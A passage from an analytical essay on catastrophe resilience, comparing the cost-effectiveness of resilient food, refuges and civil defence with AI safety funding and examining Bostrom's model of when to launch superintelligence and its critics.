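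Survivors would need less ore than people did in 1800. The world's buildings, vehicles and machines contain roughly four tonnes of steel for every living person. If one person in a hundred survived, there would be about 400 tonnes for each survivor, and blacksmiths can reshape steel without melting it. Landfills also contain other metals. Turchin and Green's worry that looting would be more rewarding than making things applies to scrap metal, but survivors could learn metalwork by reworking it.

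How many people survive and how well connected they are may matter more than fuel. Factories need specialists, and specialists need enough farmers, traders and customers to support them. Great Britain had only about ten million people in 1800, although it traded with much of the world. Eight million people scattered over every continent would be in a much weaker position than eight million in one country with roads, schools and courts. Even a country that survives intact would lack some materials and parts, as Boyd and Wilson found for New Zealand.

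The population might also recover slowly. One analyst of population after catastrophes argues that people used to small families would not suddenly start having large ones, so the population might level off far below today's. At medieval growth rates, going from one billion people to eight would take about 2,000 years. Past famines and plagues are a poor guide to how the population would recover, because they struck societies that already had high birth rates. But industry began in a world of about a billion people, so it doesn't require today's population.

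Denkenberger and colleagues give two more reasons why recovery might fail. The climate might become less stable than it has been for the past 10,000 years, which would make farming harder. A long collapse would leave a small, poor population exposed to the next great eruption or asteroid. Gangs or a dictatorship might also prevent trade and schooling for generations. But as long as survivors could read, they would start with knowledge that the first farmers lacked, such as that germs cause disease and that electricity can do work.

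### What would change the outcome, and what only the date?

In the timing model, a measure raises r, the recoverable fraction, only if it enables a recovery that would otherwise have failed. On the impersonal view, speeding up a recovery that would have happened anyway is worth much less, because natural hazards would add only about a 0.1% chance of extinction for each thousand years of delay, at least after the population was well established.

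Keeping society working in one region would probably do the most to help survivors rebuild, because it would preserve specialists, schools and trust together, so survivors wouldn't have to try to recover them from books. Preparing for the loss of industry would help, since it aims to prevent the famine in which such a society would fall apart. If no region came through, literacy and a set of practical books would matter most, because without them the survivors' descendants might have to rediscover science. Many copies of a rebuilding manual, printed on good paper and stored where people are likely to survive, could then determine whether they rebuild. The case for these manuals is only moderately strong, because ordinary libraries might do the same job.

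Scrap metal, easily reached coal and the seed vault would mostly affect how fast survivors rebuilt, not whether they did. Survivors with neither coal nor forests and rivers nearby might fail to rebuild for lack of fuel, but not all survivors would be in that position. The lunar archives and Memory of Mankind would not affect either the speed or the outcome, because anyone able to use them would already have rebuilt.

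How quickly survivors rebuild can still decide whether they succeed when something they need is running out, such as first-hand knowledge of a trade. They can learn a trade from people who practised it before the catastrophe if they restart it within about fifty years. After several centuries, they will have to work from whatever books have survived, provided that someone has kept teaching children to read.

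## What would resilience cost, and what would it buy?

Preparing the world to produce food with little sunlight would cost about $100 million, according to researchers who mostly work at the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED). In *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes*, Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2022) concluded that even the 100 millionth dollar would probably do more for humanity's long-term future if spent on this preparation than on AI safety research.

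The money would pay for research, planning and pilot plants, not for stocks of food. Engineers would work out how to quickly convert factories, such as those that now make microbial protein for fish feed, and governments would get plans to follow. A pilot plant for a new chemical process typically costs $1 million to $20 million. The cheapest step is making sure leaders hear about these foods during a catastrophe. Storing five to ten years of food for everyone would cost far more, and buying it quickly would leave millions more people malnourished in the meantime.

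### Two sets of guesses

Denkenberger and colleagues ran the same model with two sets of inputs. One set draws on a survey that ALLFED sent to 32 researchers of global catastrophic risk. Eight replied, of whom four had ties to ALLFED and two were co-authors of the paper. The other set comes from Anders Sandberg, also a co-author. The table gives the averages.

| Input | Survey version | Sandberg's version |
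|---|---|---|
| Cost of preparing | $80 million | $40 million |
| Years that the preparation stays useful | 20 | 75 |
| Yearly chance of a full-scale nuclear war | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Share of humanity's long-term potential lost in that war | 42% | 7% |
| Yearly chance of a sudden 10% drop in world food production | 3% | 0.9% |
| Share of potential lost in that drop | 13% | 0.03% |
| Share of the war's long-term loss that preparation prevents | 30% | 20% |
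| Share of the drop's long-term loss that preparation prevents | 30% | 30% |

The survey supplied only the shares lost and prevented. The cost and the useful life came from earlier work by Denkenberger, and the chance of war came from a 2013 study of how a false alarm could lead the United States or Russia to launch its missiles. The team turned that study's range into a beta distribution, a standard curve for an uncertain probability, with parameters 0.61 and 30.19. Its mean is 0.61/(0.61 + 30.19), or about 2% a year. Each year without a war adds one to the second parameter, so the 47 years without one from 1975 to 2022 lower the mean to about 0.8%. Further years without a war would lower it again, so the average over the programme's useful life is 0.6%.

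That chance is high even though it leaves out deliberate attacks and any war involving China. It implies a 45% chance of war over a century, whereas Ord's estimate for a full-scale nuclear war is 5%.

### How the simulation arrives at 84%

For each kind of catastrophe, the yearly benefit of being prepared is

chance of the catastrophe × share of potential lost × share of that loss prevented

A year of being prepared is worth about 0.2% of humanity's long-term potential on the survey's averages, with 0.08% from nuclear war and 0.12% from smaller food shocks. On Sandberg's averages it is worth about 0.007%, nearly all of it from nuclear war.

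The team adapted its model of AI safety from earlier work by the Oxford Prioritisation Project, a group that compared ways to spend a donation. The team assumes that the chance of an AI catastrophe is about 5%, that about 500 people will be working on safety when dangerous systems arrive, and that doubling their work would prevent 3% of the bad outcomes. It also assumes that a new researcher costs $6 million over a career and draws in others, adding 2.3 people to the field on average.

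All of these inputs are uncertain, so the team ran a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picked a random value for each input from its range, calculated the benefit of a dollar spent on food and of a dollar spent on AI safety, and repeated this 32,000 times. The team also assumed logarithmic returns, meaning the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to the total already spent. Since people had spent less than $1 million on resilient food, the next dollar was worth far more than the 100 millionth. For AI safety, the team estimated the value of a dollar spent after the first $3 billion.

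| Dollar spent on food | Survey: advantage over AI safety | Survey: chance that food is better | Sandberg: advantage | Sandberg: chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The next one | 400 times | 98% | 100 times | 99% |
| The average one | 20 times | 92% | 10 times | 97% |
| The 100 millionth | 6 times | 84% | 4 times | 93% |

The 84% is the share of simulated cases in which resilient food did better. It measures how much the chosen ranges overlap and is not a success rate from any trial.

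The paper's ratios are rough. In the survey version, the published range for the benefit of an average dollar spent on food is 100 to 200 times higher than the range for AI safety, which is hard to reconcile with a 20-fold advantage. The calculations below scale the published ratios, which favour food less than these ranges do.

### Which guesses matter most?

The survey version depends most on the damage from a 10% drop in food production, and Sandberg's depends most on the chance of nuclear war. The next table changes the inputs and recalculates the advantage of spending the last dollar on the food programme rather than on AI safety. A figure below one means AI safety is the better use. The new figures for nuclear war follow from Ord's estimates of a 5% chance of full-scale war and a 0.1% chance of permanent ruin, which Shulman and Thornley quote in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent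 Catastrophes*. His estimates imply that one such war in fifty would cause permanent ruin.

| Change | Survey version | Sandberg's version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 4 |
| A 10% food shock costs 0.03% of humanity's potential | 2.4 | 4 |
| A nuclear war costs 2% of it | 3.8 | 1.2 |
| Both of these | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| The chance of nuclear war is 0.05% a year | 3.8 | 0.4 |
| The preparation is useful for only 10 years | 3 | 0.5 |
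| The programme costs $1 billion | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| The risk from AI is 10% | 3.2 | 2.2 |

In the survey version, resilient food keeps its lead after most single changes because it helps in two kinds of catastrophe. But the value it gets from the smaller shocks is hard to believe. If a 10% food shortfall happened in 3% of years and reduced humanity's potential by 13% each time, a century of such shocks would destroy about a third of that potential. The survey's example of such a shock was the eruption behind the cold summer of 1816, yet industry spread across the world in the century that followed. Without the value from smaller shocks, resilient food keeps its lead only if we believe a nuclear war would reduce humanity's prospects by far more than 2%.

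The 2% is probably too low for this purpose because it counts only permanent ruin. The survey also asked about indirect harm, such as survivors with worse values passing them on to an advanced AI. A figure between Ord's 2% and Sandberg's 7% seems reasonable. In that range, in Sandberg's version, the last dollar spent on resilient food is worth about one to four times as much as a dollar spent on AI safety.

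Denkenberger and colleagues report that their result is robust, because reversing it required setting three inputs to their most pessimistic values in the survey version and five in Sandberg's. They ran this test on the next dollar spent, which starts out 400 or 100 times ahead of AI safety, depending on the version. With both of the changed losses in the table, the next dollar would still be about eight times as good as AI safety in the survey version and 29 times as good in Sandberg's. The case for spending the first few million is therefore much stronger than the case for spending the last few million, as long as small sums achieve something.

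### What independent evaluators thought

The Unjournal, which pays experts to assess research in public, commissioned three evaluations of the paper. In early 2023, Bates, Hanea and Janzwood gave it overall marks of 40, 80 and 65 out of 100. All three thought its question was important, but they disagreed about how far its numbers could be relied on.

Alex Bates, a cost-effectiveness analyst, made the most serious criticisms. One was that the paper never compares food with doing nothing, so a mediocre case for food could look excellent beside a poor case for AI safety. The paper does assume a low return on AI safety, where doubling all the safety work prevents only 3% of bad outcomes. If it prevented 18%, AI safety would be as cost-effective as the last dollar spent on food in the survey version.

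Bates also called it "prima facie absurd" that $86 million could prevent some 40% of the harm from a nuclear war. The estimate excludes raw materials and depends on supply chains surviving. He doubted that returns would be logarithmic, because if a food is useless until its developers finish the work, the first dollar buys nothing and the 400-fold advantage disappears. If resilient foods would be cheap enough to help poor people in a 10% shortfall, companies might develop them for profit without donations. He concluded that it would be premature to move money from AI safety to food based on this paper alone.

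Anca Hanea, who studies expert judgement, asked why the researchers trusted the structure of their model when they had varied only its inputs. Scott Janzwood, a political scientist who disclosed that Sandberg was a friend, worried that officials would mistake the 84% for a measured frequency.

In their published reply, the researchers agreed that their cost estimate was probably too low and said they had since raised it. They defended the early spending by saying that cheap research had already shown which foods deserved priority. They said Sandberg had not seen the survey's figures before he chose his own, which answers a suspicion Bates had raised. They also said they had compared food with AI safety because many people consider AI the greatest existential risk, and that they wanted more money for food without reducing funding for AI safety.

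The admission about cost matters because a tenfold increase, shown in the table's $1 billion row, would make the last dollar much less cost-effective than spending on AI safety in both versions. The $1 billion figure is only a guess at how far the estimate might rise.

*Speedrun demonstrate the ability to rapidly scale food* makes a separate, very rough estimate for pilot projects to expand food production quickly. It puts the cost of lowering existential risk by 0.01 percentage points at about $260 million, while dividing the average cost by the average benefit in the 2022 paper gives less than $1 million for the same reduction. The rough estimate is presented as an example of research by junior generalists and ranges from $2.2 million to $2.7 billion, but even the bottom of that range is above both of the paper's figures.

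### Preparing for a loss of industry

In 2021 Denkenberger and colleagues made the same comparison for disasters in which power grids and factories stop working. The preparations, which include the radio network and plans for farming without machines, would cost about $30 million in one version of the analysis and $50 million in the other. The version based on a poll at an effective altruism conference gives an 88% chance that the last dollar of that budget does more good than a dollar for AI safety, while the version with Sandberg's figures gives 50%. For the next dollar spent, both versions give about 99%.

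The two papers use the same model of AI safety, so an error in it would distort both. Denkenberger and colleagues say in a post about the 2021 paper that AI safety is the more important cause overall and should receive more money in total. Their claim is about where the next few tens of millions should go.

### Safer AI is not the same as sooner AI

Both papers compare the cost-effectiveness of resilience with that of research to make AI less dangerous, which people who want to delay advanced AI hope to do with the extra time. Neither compares resilience with faster AI development, so a reader could accept every number in both papers and still think that humanity should build advanced AI soon.

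The survey's estimates, which make resilient food look so valuable, also support haste with advanced AI, even after the food programme has reduced the risk. They imply that humanity loses 0.25% of its prospects a year to nuclear war and another 0.39% to smaller food shocks. Together that is more than six times the background hazard in Binder's example. If this loss counts as permanent risk, and AI risk starts at 10% and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is about five years. Preparing resilient food would prevent 30% of the loss and lengthen the best wait to a little over eight years.

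Sandberg's figures are more favourable to delay. They imply a hazard from nuclear war of about 0.035% a year, which fits within Binder's hazard of 0.1%. A food programme that cut the nuclear hazard by a fifth would lengthen the best wait of 23 years by about nine months.

The AI model's low estimate of what safety research achieves also affects the case for delaying advanced AI. If doubling all the safety work prevents only 3% of bad outcomes, then a delay long enough to double the work would lower a 10% risk to 9.7%. At Binder's hazard, that reduction would justify a delay of at most about three years. Anyone who favours food because safety research achieves so little should therefore expect little from delay, unless extra time leads to better ideas than extra money does.

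The papers support a narrower claim, that some of the harm from waiting comes from dangers a small programme might reduce, and that such a programme is worth more if humanity waits. Food preparation kept ready through a thirty-year delay protects people for thirty years. If advanced AI arrives in ten years and either ends the danger or ends humanity, the preparation can be useful for only those ten years, which is why that change in the table weakens the case for food so much.

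AI safety has also become much less neglected. The 2022 paper put its funding at about $10 million a year. According to Manifund, a platform for charitable grants, the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and training new people in 2025 alone. At that rate the field would pass the paper's $3 billion mark in under nine years. *AI safety funder bulletin* reports that the adviser Longview directed more than $60 million in 2025, over twice its 2024 total. If returns are logarithmic, this growth makes a further dollar for AI safety worth less, which strengthens the relative case for food. But much of the growth may reflect a belief that AI risk is larger or nearer than the model assumed, which would weaken that case.

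Other risks have not attracted money on this scale. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which makes grants to reduce global catastrophic risks, gave about 86% of its 2025 funding to work on AI and 7% to biosecurity, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*.

### What would an ordinary government budget pay for?

Governments have reason to spend more on guarding against catastrophes even if they don't care about the distant future. Shulman and Thornley argue this using standard cost-benefit analysis, which compares a policy's cost with what citizens would pay for its benefit.

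"How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?" considers a ten-year package of measures for the United States: better vaccines and protective equipment, continuous monitoring for new pathogens, steps to avoid nuclear war, and research on AI safety. The paper estimates that the package would cost less than $400 billion and lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by 0.1 percentage points. In a world of nine billion, each American would have at least a 5/9 chance of dying in such a catastrophe, so the package would save about 180,000 American lives in expectation. American agencies value a life saved through a small reduction in risk at $7 million or more, which makes the benefit about $1.27 trillion. If the whole benefit comes at the end of the decade and is discounted at 7% a year, it is still worth $646 billion.

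The weak point is the assumed 0.1-percentage-point cut in risk, which Shulman and Thornley defend only as a low bar. They put the chance of a catastrophe on this scale at about 1.85% a decade, so the package has to remove roughly a thirtieth of that risk to cover its cost. A reduction of that size is plausible for so much money, but nobody has measured it.

Resilient food is not in the package, but it would pass the same test. *Cost-Effectiveness of Interventions for Alternate Food to Address Agricultural Catastrophes Globally* (Denkenberger, Pearce and colleagues, 2016) estimated that a 10% loss of food production could kill about 500 million people. The later paper cites its estimated cost per expected life saved as between $0.20 and $400. The more cautious calculation for a nuclear winter, which gave about 10 million lives saved by 2100, implies about 2.7 million for twenty years of preparation.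 If that preparation cost $1 billion, each life saved would cost under $400. Even if the estimate were a thousand times too hopeful, the cost per life would be under $400,000, which would still satisfy an American regulator.

Refuges fail the test because they save so few of the people now alive. Take Jebari's shelter for 150 people, at $20 billion, or ten times the cost of a submarine. If there is a 1% chance over a decade of a catastrophe that only its residents would survive, the shelter saves 1.5 lives in expectation. The American government would value those at about $18 million, less than a thousandth of the cost. Shulman and Thornley call refuges "pure longtermist goods" because nearly all the benefit goes to people who don't exist yet.

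Cheap shelters are a partial exception. A place in the inflatable design costs about $10,900, so it would be worth the price if it lowered the occupant's chance of dying by about one in a thousand over the shelter's life. By Ord's figures, an engineered pandemic has about a 0.3% chance per decade of ruining humanity's prospects, so the shelter would have to save its occupants in almost a third of those cases to be worth the price. Few shelters would manage that if some occupants were already infected when they went in.

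Shulman and Thornley would still let governments build refuges if citizens want them for moral reasons. American agencies already count what people will pay to uphold moral commitments, such as making buildings accessible to wheelchair users. If each American paid $5 a year for the sake of future generations, that would raise $1.65 billion a year, enough to build one of Jebari's shelters every twelve years or many plastic ones. In one survey, 23% of people judged extinction uniquely bad compared with a disaster that kills nearly everyone. That share rose to 50% when the researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences. But agreeing with a statement in a survey doesn't show that people would pay for refuges, and nobody has put the $5 to a vote.

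### Would preparation make war more likely?

Protection against a danger can make people more willing to risk it, an effect economists call moral hazard. Americans argued about this throughout the Cold War. Supporters of civil defence saw fallout shelters and evacuation plans as insurance that would save millions of lives if deterrence failed. Critics replied that a leader who thought the country could survive a nuclear war would take more risks in a crisis, and that a rival might see the shelters as a sign that the United States was preparing to attack. In the 1980s many American towns refused to take part in federal evacuation plans, partly for these reasons.

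Resilient food might have a similar effect by making nuclear winter less frightening. Mikhail Gorbachev said that studies of nuclear winter were one reason he reduced the Soviet arsenal, and Denkenberger and colleagues used this episode to estimate the effect's size. Arsenals shrank by about 20% while the Cold War lasted, which they think lowered the damage a war could do by about 10%, since the warheads removed would have hit the least populated targets. Meanwhile, the expected death toll from a nuclear war rose roughly tenfold, from hundreds of millions to billions. Dividing the 10% fall in damage by the rise of about 1,000% in expected deaths gives 0.01, so they estimate that moral hazard would cancel about 1% of the benefit of preparing. The survey version uses 4%, in case this is too low, and Sandberg's uses 0.4%, because the Soviet Union was also running out of money.

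The same evidence can support a much larger allowance for moral hazard. If leaders came to believe that food plans had removed the threat of nuclear winter, arsenals might grow back and undo the whole 10% fall in damage. A programme that prevented 30% of the long-term loss would then prevent only about 22%, so moral hazard would cancel about a quarter of its benefit. If leaders believed only that the loss was 30% smaller, the allowance would be close to the survey version's 4%. The evidence is thin because it comes from one episode in one country, and it concerns the size of arsenals, not the decision to use them.

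Preparation would do net harm to humanity's prospects only if it made war much more likely. A programme that prevents 30% of the loss from a war breaks even if it makes war 43% more likely, and one that prevents 20% breaks even at 25%. Increases that large seem improbable. Denkenberger and colleagues doubt that leaders in a crisis would think much about famine in countries that were not under attack, and growing seaweed does not protect a capital from missiles. The bunkers that at least nine governments have built for themselves are a more direct temptation, because they protect the people who would decide whether to go to war.

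## Does resilience answer the argument from people who are dying now?

About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from ageing and disease. Refuges and seaweed farms would save almost none of them, but a superintelligence that worked as intended might find cures. People now alive therefore have a reason to want advanced AI sooner, and that reason would remain even if humanity could recover from every catastrophe.

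*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) develops this argument on the person-affecting view. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. Without an operation, the patient faces a small risk of death each day, which adds up over time. Bypass surgery might kill the patient at once, but success would bring many more years in better health. Other writers had likened building superintelligence to Russian roulette, which Bostrom thinks is misleading because people will also die if no one builds it.

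A Marginal Revolution blog post announced Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* in February 2026. The copies on his website and on LessWrong, a discussion site, are both still version 1.0, but Bostrom writes in the first that it is "clear" that people now alive would live longer on average if superintelligence came reasonably soon, and in the second that this is "plausible". He left the impersonal view for future work, which he says "might never get done".

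### What risk would the patient accept?

In Bostrom's simplest model, people either launch superintelligence today or never launch it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left, since life expectancy at birth is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. With it, Bostrom assumes that medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, who has about a 0.07% chance of dying each year. At that constant rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average. If the launch has a chance x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy as long as

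(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. More generally, let m<sub>0</sub> and m<sub>1</sub> be the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and let q<sub>0</sub> and q<sub>1</sub> be the quality of life before and after. Launching now is better than never launching if

x < 1 − (q<sub>0</sub> × m<sub>1</sub>)/(q<sub>1</sub> × m<sub>0</sub>)

If life after the launch were twice as good, the limit would be 98.6%. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life and didn't improve its quality, the limit would be 33%. All these limits assume that every survivor gets the treatment, which several readers doubted. If only one survivor in ten got it and the rest lived out their 40 years, survivors would live another 176 years on average and the limit would fall from 97% to 77%.

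Bostrom told one critic that he meant the 97% only as the point where life expectancy stops rising, not as an acceptable risk. But he titled his table of these limits "Acceptable AI-risk".

### How long should the patient wait?

A patient can also wait for a better surgeon. As in Binder's model, suppose that AI risk is now p and that research removes a fraction k of it each year. During a year's wait, a share m<sub>0</sub> of people die and lose their chance, 1 − p, of a very long life. The others become more likely to survive the launch, by kp. They also live one ordinary year, which is worth a fraction m<sub>1</sub> of the long life they hope for. Waiting therefore pays as long as

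kp + m<sub>1</sub> > m<sub>0</sub>(1 − p)

and the best moment to launch is when

p = (m<sub>0</sub> − m<sub>1</sub>)/(k + m<sub>0</sub>)

This is the earlier formula for a danger that never fully passes, with a person's yearly chance of dying in place of humanity's yearly chance of permanent ruin. Forty remaining years of life imply a death rate of 2.5% a year, 25 times the background hazard in Binder's example. If AI risk falls by 10% a year, people should launch once it is down to about 19%, compared with about 1% in Binder's example. For a starting risk of 10%, Binder's model gives a wait of 23 years and Bostrom's gives no wait.

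The table shows some of Bostrom's waiting times.

| Yearly fall in AI risk | AI risk 5% today | 20% today | 50% today | 80% today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 14 years |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Bostrom then makes the people in the model more cautious. Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them, so he assumes that extra years are worth less to someone who already expects many. He also discounts the future by 3% a year and makes life after the launch twice as good. If AI risk falls by 10% a year, these changes together change the waits in the table by little more than a year. People who start with a risk of 50% or more would still launch once it had fallen to about 21%.

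### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Safety research may go fastest once the dangerous system exists, because researchers can then test it and use it to help them. Bostrom therefore splits the wait into Phase 1, which lasts until someone can build the system, and Phase 2, which is any pause between that point and full deployment. In one of his scenarios, Phase 1 lasts five years and research removes 5% of the remaining risk a year. In Phase 2, the rate starts at 70% a year for about three and a half months, then falls to 25% for a year, 5% for five years and 2% after that.

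The first 1.3 years of Phase 2 cut the risk by nearly half, which would take more than twelve years at the Phase 1 rate. At a starting risk of 20% or 50%, the best policy would be to skip the five years of Phase 1 if that were possible, pause for 1.3 years and launch. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He adds that the models don't by themselves support any policy, and that a badly run pause could move the work to less careful countries or become a permanent ban.

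He also changes the death rate in Phase 2. The next table gives the best pause in the scenario with a five-year Phase 1.

| Yearly death rate in Phase 2 | AI risk 5% today | 20% today | 50% today | 80% today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (doubled) | none | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 2.5% (unchanged) | 3.6 months | 9.4 months | 1.3 years | 2.2 years |
| 0.07% | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 7.4 years |
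| 0.07%, with a lower discount rate | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 22.2 years |

The same pause lengths recur because each pause ends when a period of fast research ends. Bostrom considers a doubled death rate, in case early AI systems make the world more dangerous, and it shortens the pause by less than a year. To double the death rate, other catastrophes would have to kill half of humanity about once every 20 years.

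### Why resilience barely changes the answer

Suppose a catastrophe that would kill half of humanity has a 0.1% to 1% chance of happening each year. That risk adds 0.05 to 0.5 percentage points to each person's yearly chance of dying. This comes on top of the 2.5%, because ordinary life expectancy leaves out such rare events. Preparation good enough to prevent all of those deaths would remove the added risk. The calculation is not Bostrom's, but it uses his model, with AI risk falling by 10% a year.

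| Situation | Yearly death rate | Highest AI risk at which launching now beats never launching | Best wait, AI risk 20% today | Best wait, AI risk 50% today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% yearly chance, no preparation | 3.0% | 97.6% | none | 8.0 years |
| 0.1% yearly chance, no preparation | 2.55% | 97.2% | 6 months | 9.2 years |
| Either chance, perfect preparation | 2.5% | 97.1% | 8 months | 9.4 years |

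At the lower chance, perfect preparation lengthens the wait by two months. At the higher chance, 1% a year, it adds 8 to 17 months. That chance is hard to defend, because the experts in the forecasting tournament put the yearly chance of a nuclear war or pandemic that kills even a tenth of humanity at about 0.15%.

Real preparation would do much less. A refuge for 150 people would not lower the death rate, even if it saved the species. Resilient food would do more because it feeds people alive now. But the earlier estimate of 10 million lives saved by 2100 comes to about 130,000 a year, fewer than die worldwide in a single day.

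Bostrom's constant death rate makes resilience look slightly less useful than it is. His model assumes that 2.5% of people die each year, but the actual figure is about 0.75%, or 170,000 deaths a day. Most people now alive are fairly young and will die decades from now, while a constant rate puts many of those deaths in the next few years. The model therefore overstates deaths during a short wait about threefold. With the real death rate, it is best to launch when AI risk has fallen to 6 or 7%, so if the risk starts at 10%, it is better to wait about four years than to launch at once. Perfect preparation against the 0.1% catastrophe then adds about half a year to the wait. Against the 1% catastrophe, it would account for all four years. Both figures are upper limits, because stored food cannot save people killed directly by bombs.

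### Medicine without superintelligence

Better medicine would weaken this argument in the same way that refuges weaken the argument from permanent ruin, by reducing the expected losses from waiting. In Bostrom's model, if AI risk starts at 10% and falls by a tenth each year, waiting is not worthwhile unless the death rate is below 1.25% a year, a rate that would double people's remaining life expectancy to 80 years. If medicine cut the rate to 0.25%, the best wait would be about 17 years.

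Bostrom points out that people wouldn't need to have the treatments yet. If they became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years, it could make sense to launch advanced AI 50 years from now. They would face five years at today's death rate and 45 at a tenth of it, which is about the same risk of death as nine and a half years at today's rate.

Bostrom doubts that this will happen soon. Progress against ageing has been slow, and new drugs need long clinical trials and then years to reach most of the world. AI systems short of superintelligence might speed up the research, which he gives as a further reason to pause late. Commenters on LessWrong also proposed cryonics, freezing people at death in the hope that later technology can revive them. He thinks there is at least a fair chance that present methods preserve people well enough, but hardly anyone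 signs up, and he thinks the social obstacles are formidable.

One commenter objected that Bostrom models safety research in detail but never estimates how likely a medical breakthrough is, although he admits that a breakthrough could push the best date back considerably. The criticism is fair, and Bostrom replied with the points about slow progress and low uptake but gave no numbers.

### Leaving out future people

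Most critics attacked the person-affecting view itself. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, compared it to the outlook of someone who doesn't mind killing others to avoid dying. He argued that earlier generations who followed it would have gambled humanity's survival on very small chances of immortality. The simplest model does imply this, because a 3% chance of living 1,400 years gives more expected years of life than a certain 40. Habryka also complained that Bostrom presents his surgery analogy as the right one without adding "if only people now alive count".

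Bostrom replied that he doesn't claim the view is correct. He treats it as one member of a "moral parliament", an imagined assembly in which each plausible moral theory gets some votes, and thinks it useful to find out what each theory recommends. He added that governments follow the impersonal view even less, since they spend far more on present citizens than on preventing climate change or storing nuclear waste. Habryka answered that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction. If everyone became infertile but lived happily until they died, he said, almost any politician would call it a catastrophe.

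Habryka is right about this, and even a little concern for future people makes a large difference. Another commenter rebuilt Bostrom's first timing model and asked what would happen if people gave up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations. If AI risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the wait grows from 8 months to 11 years and the risk at launch drops from about 19% to 6%, while people still expect to live about 1,000 years.

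The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit objected that living people want more than long and pleasant lives, and also want their children to be happy, the world to continue and their surroundings to make sense to them. Bostrom thinks concern for children favours waiting and concern for ageing parents favours haste, so the two roughly cancel out. He conceded that the wish for the world to continue belongs in the analysis he had put off. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematical statistician Olle Haggstrom holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to publish this half of the analysis first, and writes that the thought of the paper reaching policymakers gives him nightmares. Kulveit expected people to quote the paper loosely in favour of acceleration, and Bostrom told him this was plausible.

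Haggstrom also criticises the failure to discuss consent. A heart patient can refuse surgery, but nobody could opt out of the launch of superintelligence. Haggstrom would require consent from a solid majority of the world's population. People would also disagree about the launch date. Bostrom acknowledges that old, sick or poor people have more reason to want an early launch than young, comfortable people, and says that prioritising the worst-off would make the best date earlier. He told Kulveit, on the question of who should decide, that an analysis can inform the choice whoever makes it, and that the real decision will probably not come from a fully legitimate process.

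### Two arguments for haste, two answers

Resilience and medicine each answer only one of the arguments. The table shows how long it is best to wait on each view if AI risk is 10% today and falls by 10% a year. The second column uses Binder's model and the third uses Bostrom's.

| Measure | Only humanity's long-term future counts | Only people now alive count |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23 years | none |
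| Refuges that halve the permanent hazard by saving small groups | 30 years | none |
| Medicine that cuts the yearly death rate from 2.5% to 0.25% | 23 years | 17 years |

Resilient food could prevent a permanent collapse and would also save people now alive. Bostrom counts a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic as devastating for people now alive, even if humanity later recovered. He wrote that if people could become safe both individually and collectively, the person-affecting view would favour a much slower and more cautious approach to AI. Preparing for catastrophes could provide some of the collective safety, but the individual safety would have to come from medicine.

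## Could resilience be built in time, and does it compete with AI?

The best waits in Binder's model last for decades, long enough to build almost any refuge or food plant. Many people who build advanced AI expect it to arrive much sooner. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the longest tasks that the company's models can finish grew from about an hour and a half to 12 hours within a year. If the trend holds, AI systems in 2027 could do tasks that take a person weeks. Rodriguez, in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, cites Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's view that AI could be improving itself without human involvement that same year. Clark put the chance of that at about 30% by 2027 and 60% by the end of 2028, The Decoder reported in May 2026.

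Other forecasters expect a much longer wait. In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that its median expert expects general AI in 2050, if it arrives this century. The institute uses a demanding definition, under which the system must outperform a top professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

### Which measures would be ready?

The table shows how many years of protection each measure would give before advanced AI arrived, if work started now. The lead times are rough estimates based on similar projects, not published figures.

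| Measure | Lead time | AI at the end of 2028 | AI in 2036 | AI in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock of reusable respirators | 1 year | 1 year | 9 years | 23 years |
| Government plans for feeding people without sunlight or industry | 2 years | none | 8 years | 22 years |
| Tested plastic shelters | 3 years | none | 7 years | 21 years |
| National network to detect new pathogens | 4 years | none | 6 years | 20 years |
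| Pilot plants for resilient food | 4 years | none | 6 years | 20 years |
| Permanently staffed refuge | 10 years | none | none | 14 years |

The estimate for plans comes from the US assessment of global catastrophic risks, which Congress ordered in December 2022 and the research organisation RAND published in October 2024. Detection takes longer because the equipment has to work in many places. SecureBio, the non-profit behind the Nucleic Acid Observatory, has worked on its early-warning system for about four years and is still expanding it. A staffed refuge resembles a submarine in cost and complexity, and navies often need most of a decade to build the first submarine of a new class.

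Governments could cut some of these times in an emergency, but they are rarely quick. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to greet another tree. His complaint concerns AI policy, but it applies at least as well to resilience measures such as producing seed potatoes.

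Lead time also affects when it is best to build advanced AI. In the earlier example, with a background hazard of 1.5% a year and an AI risk of 10%, resilience that halved the hazard changed the best policy from building AI at once to waiting 3.6 years. That assumed the resilience worked from the first day. If people have to develop it first, they face the full hazard in the meantime, and waiting is better only if the work takes less than about ten months. So where the background hazard is high enough to justify haste, resilience can reverse the decision only if it is almost ready.

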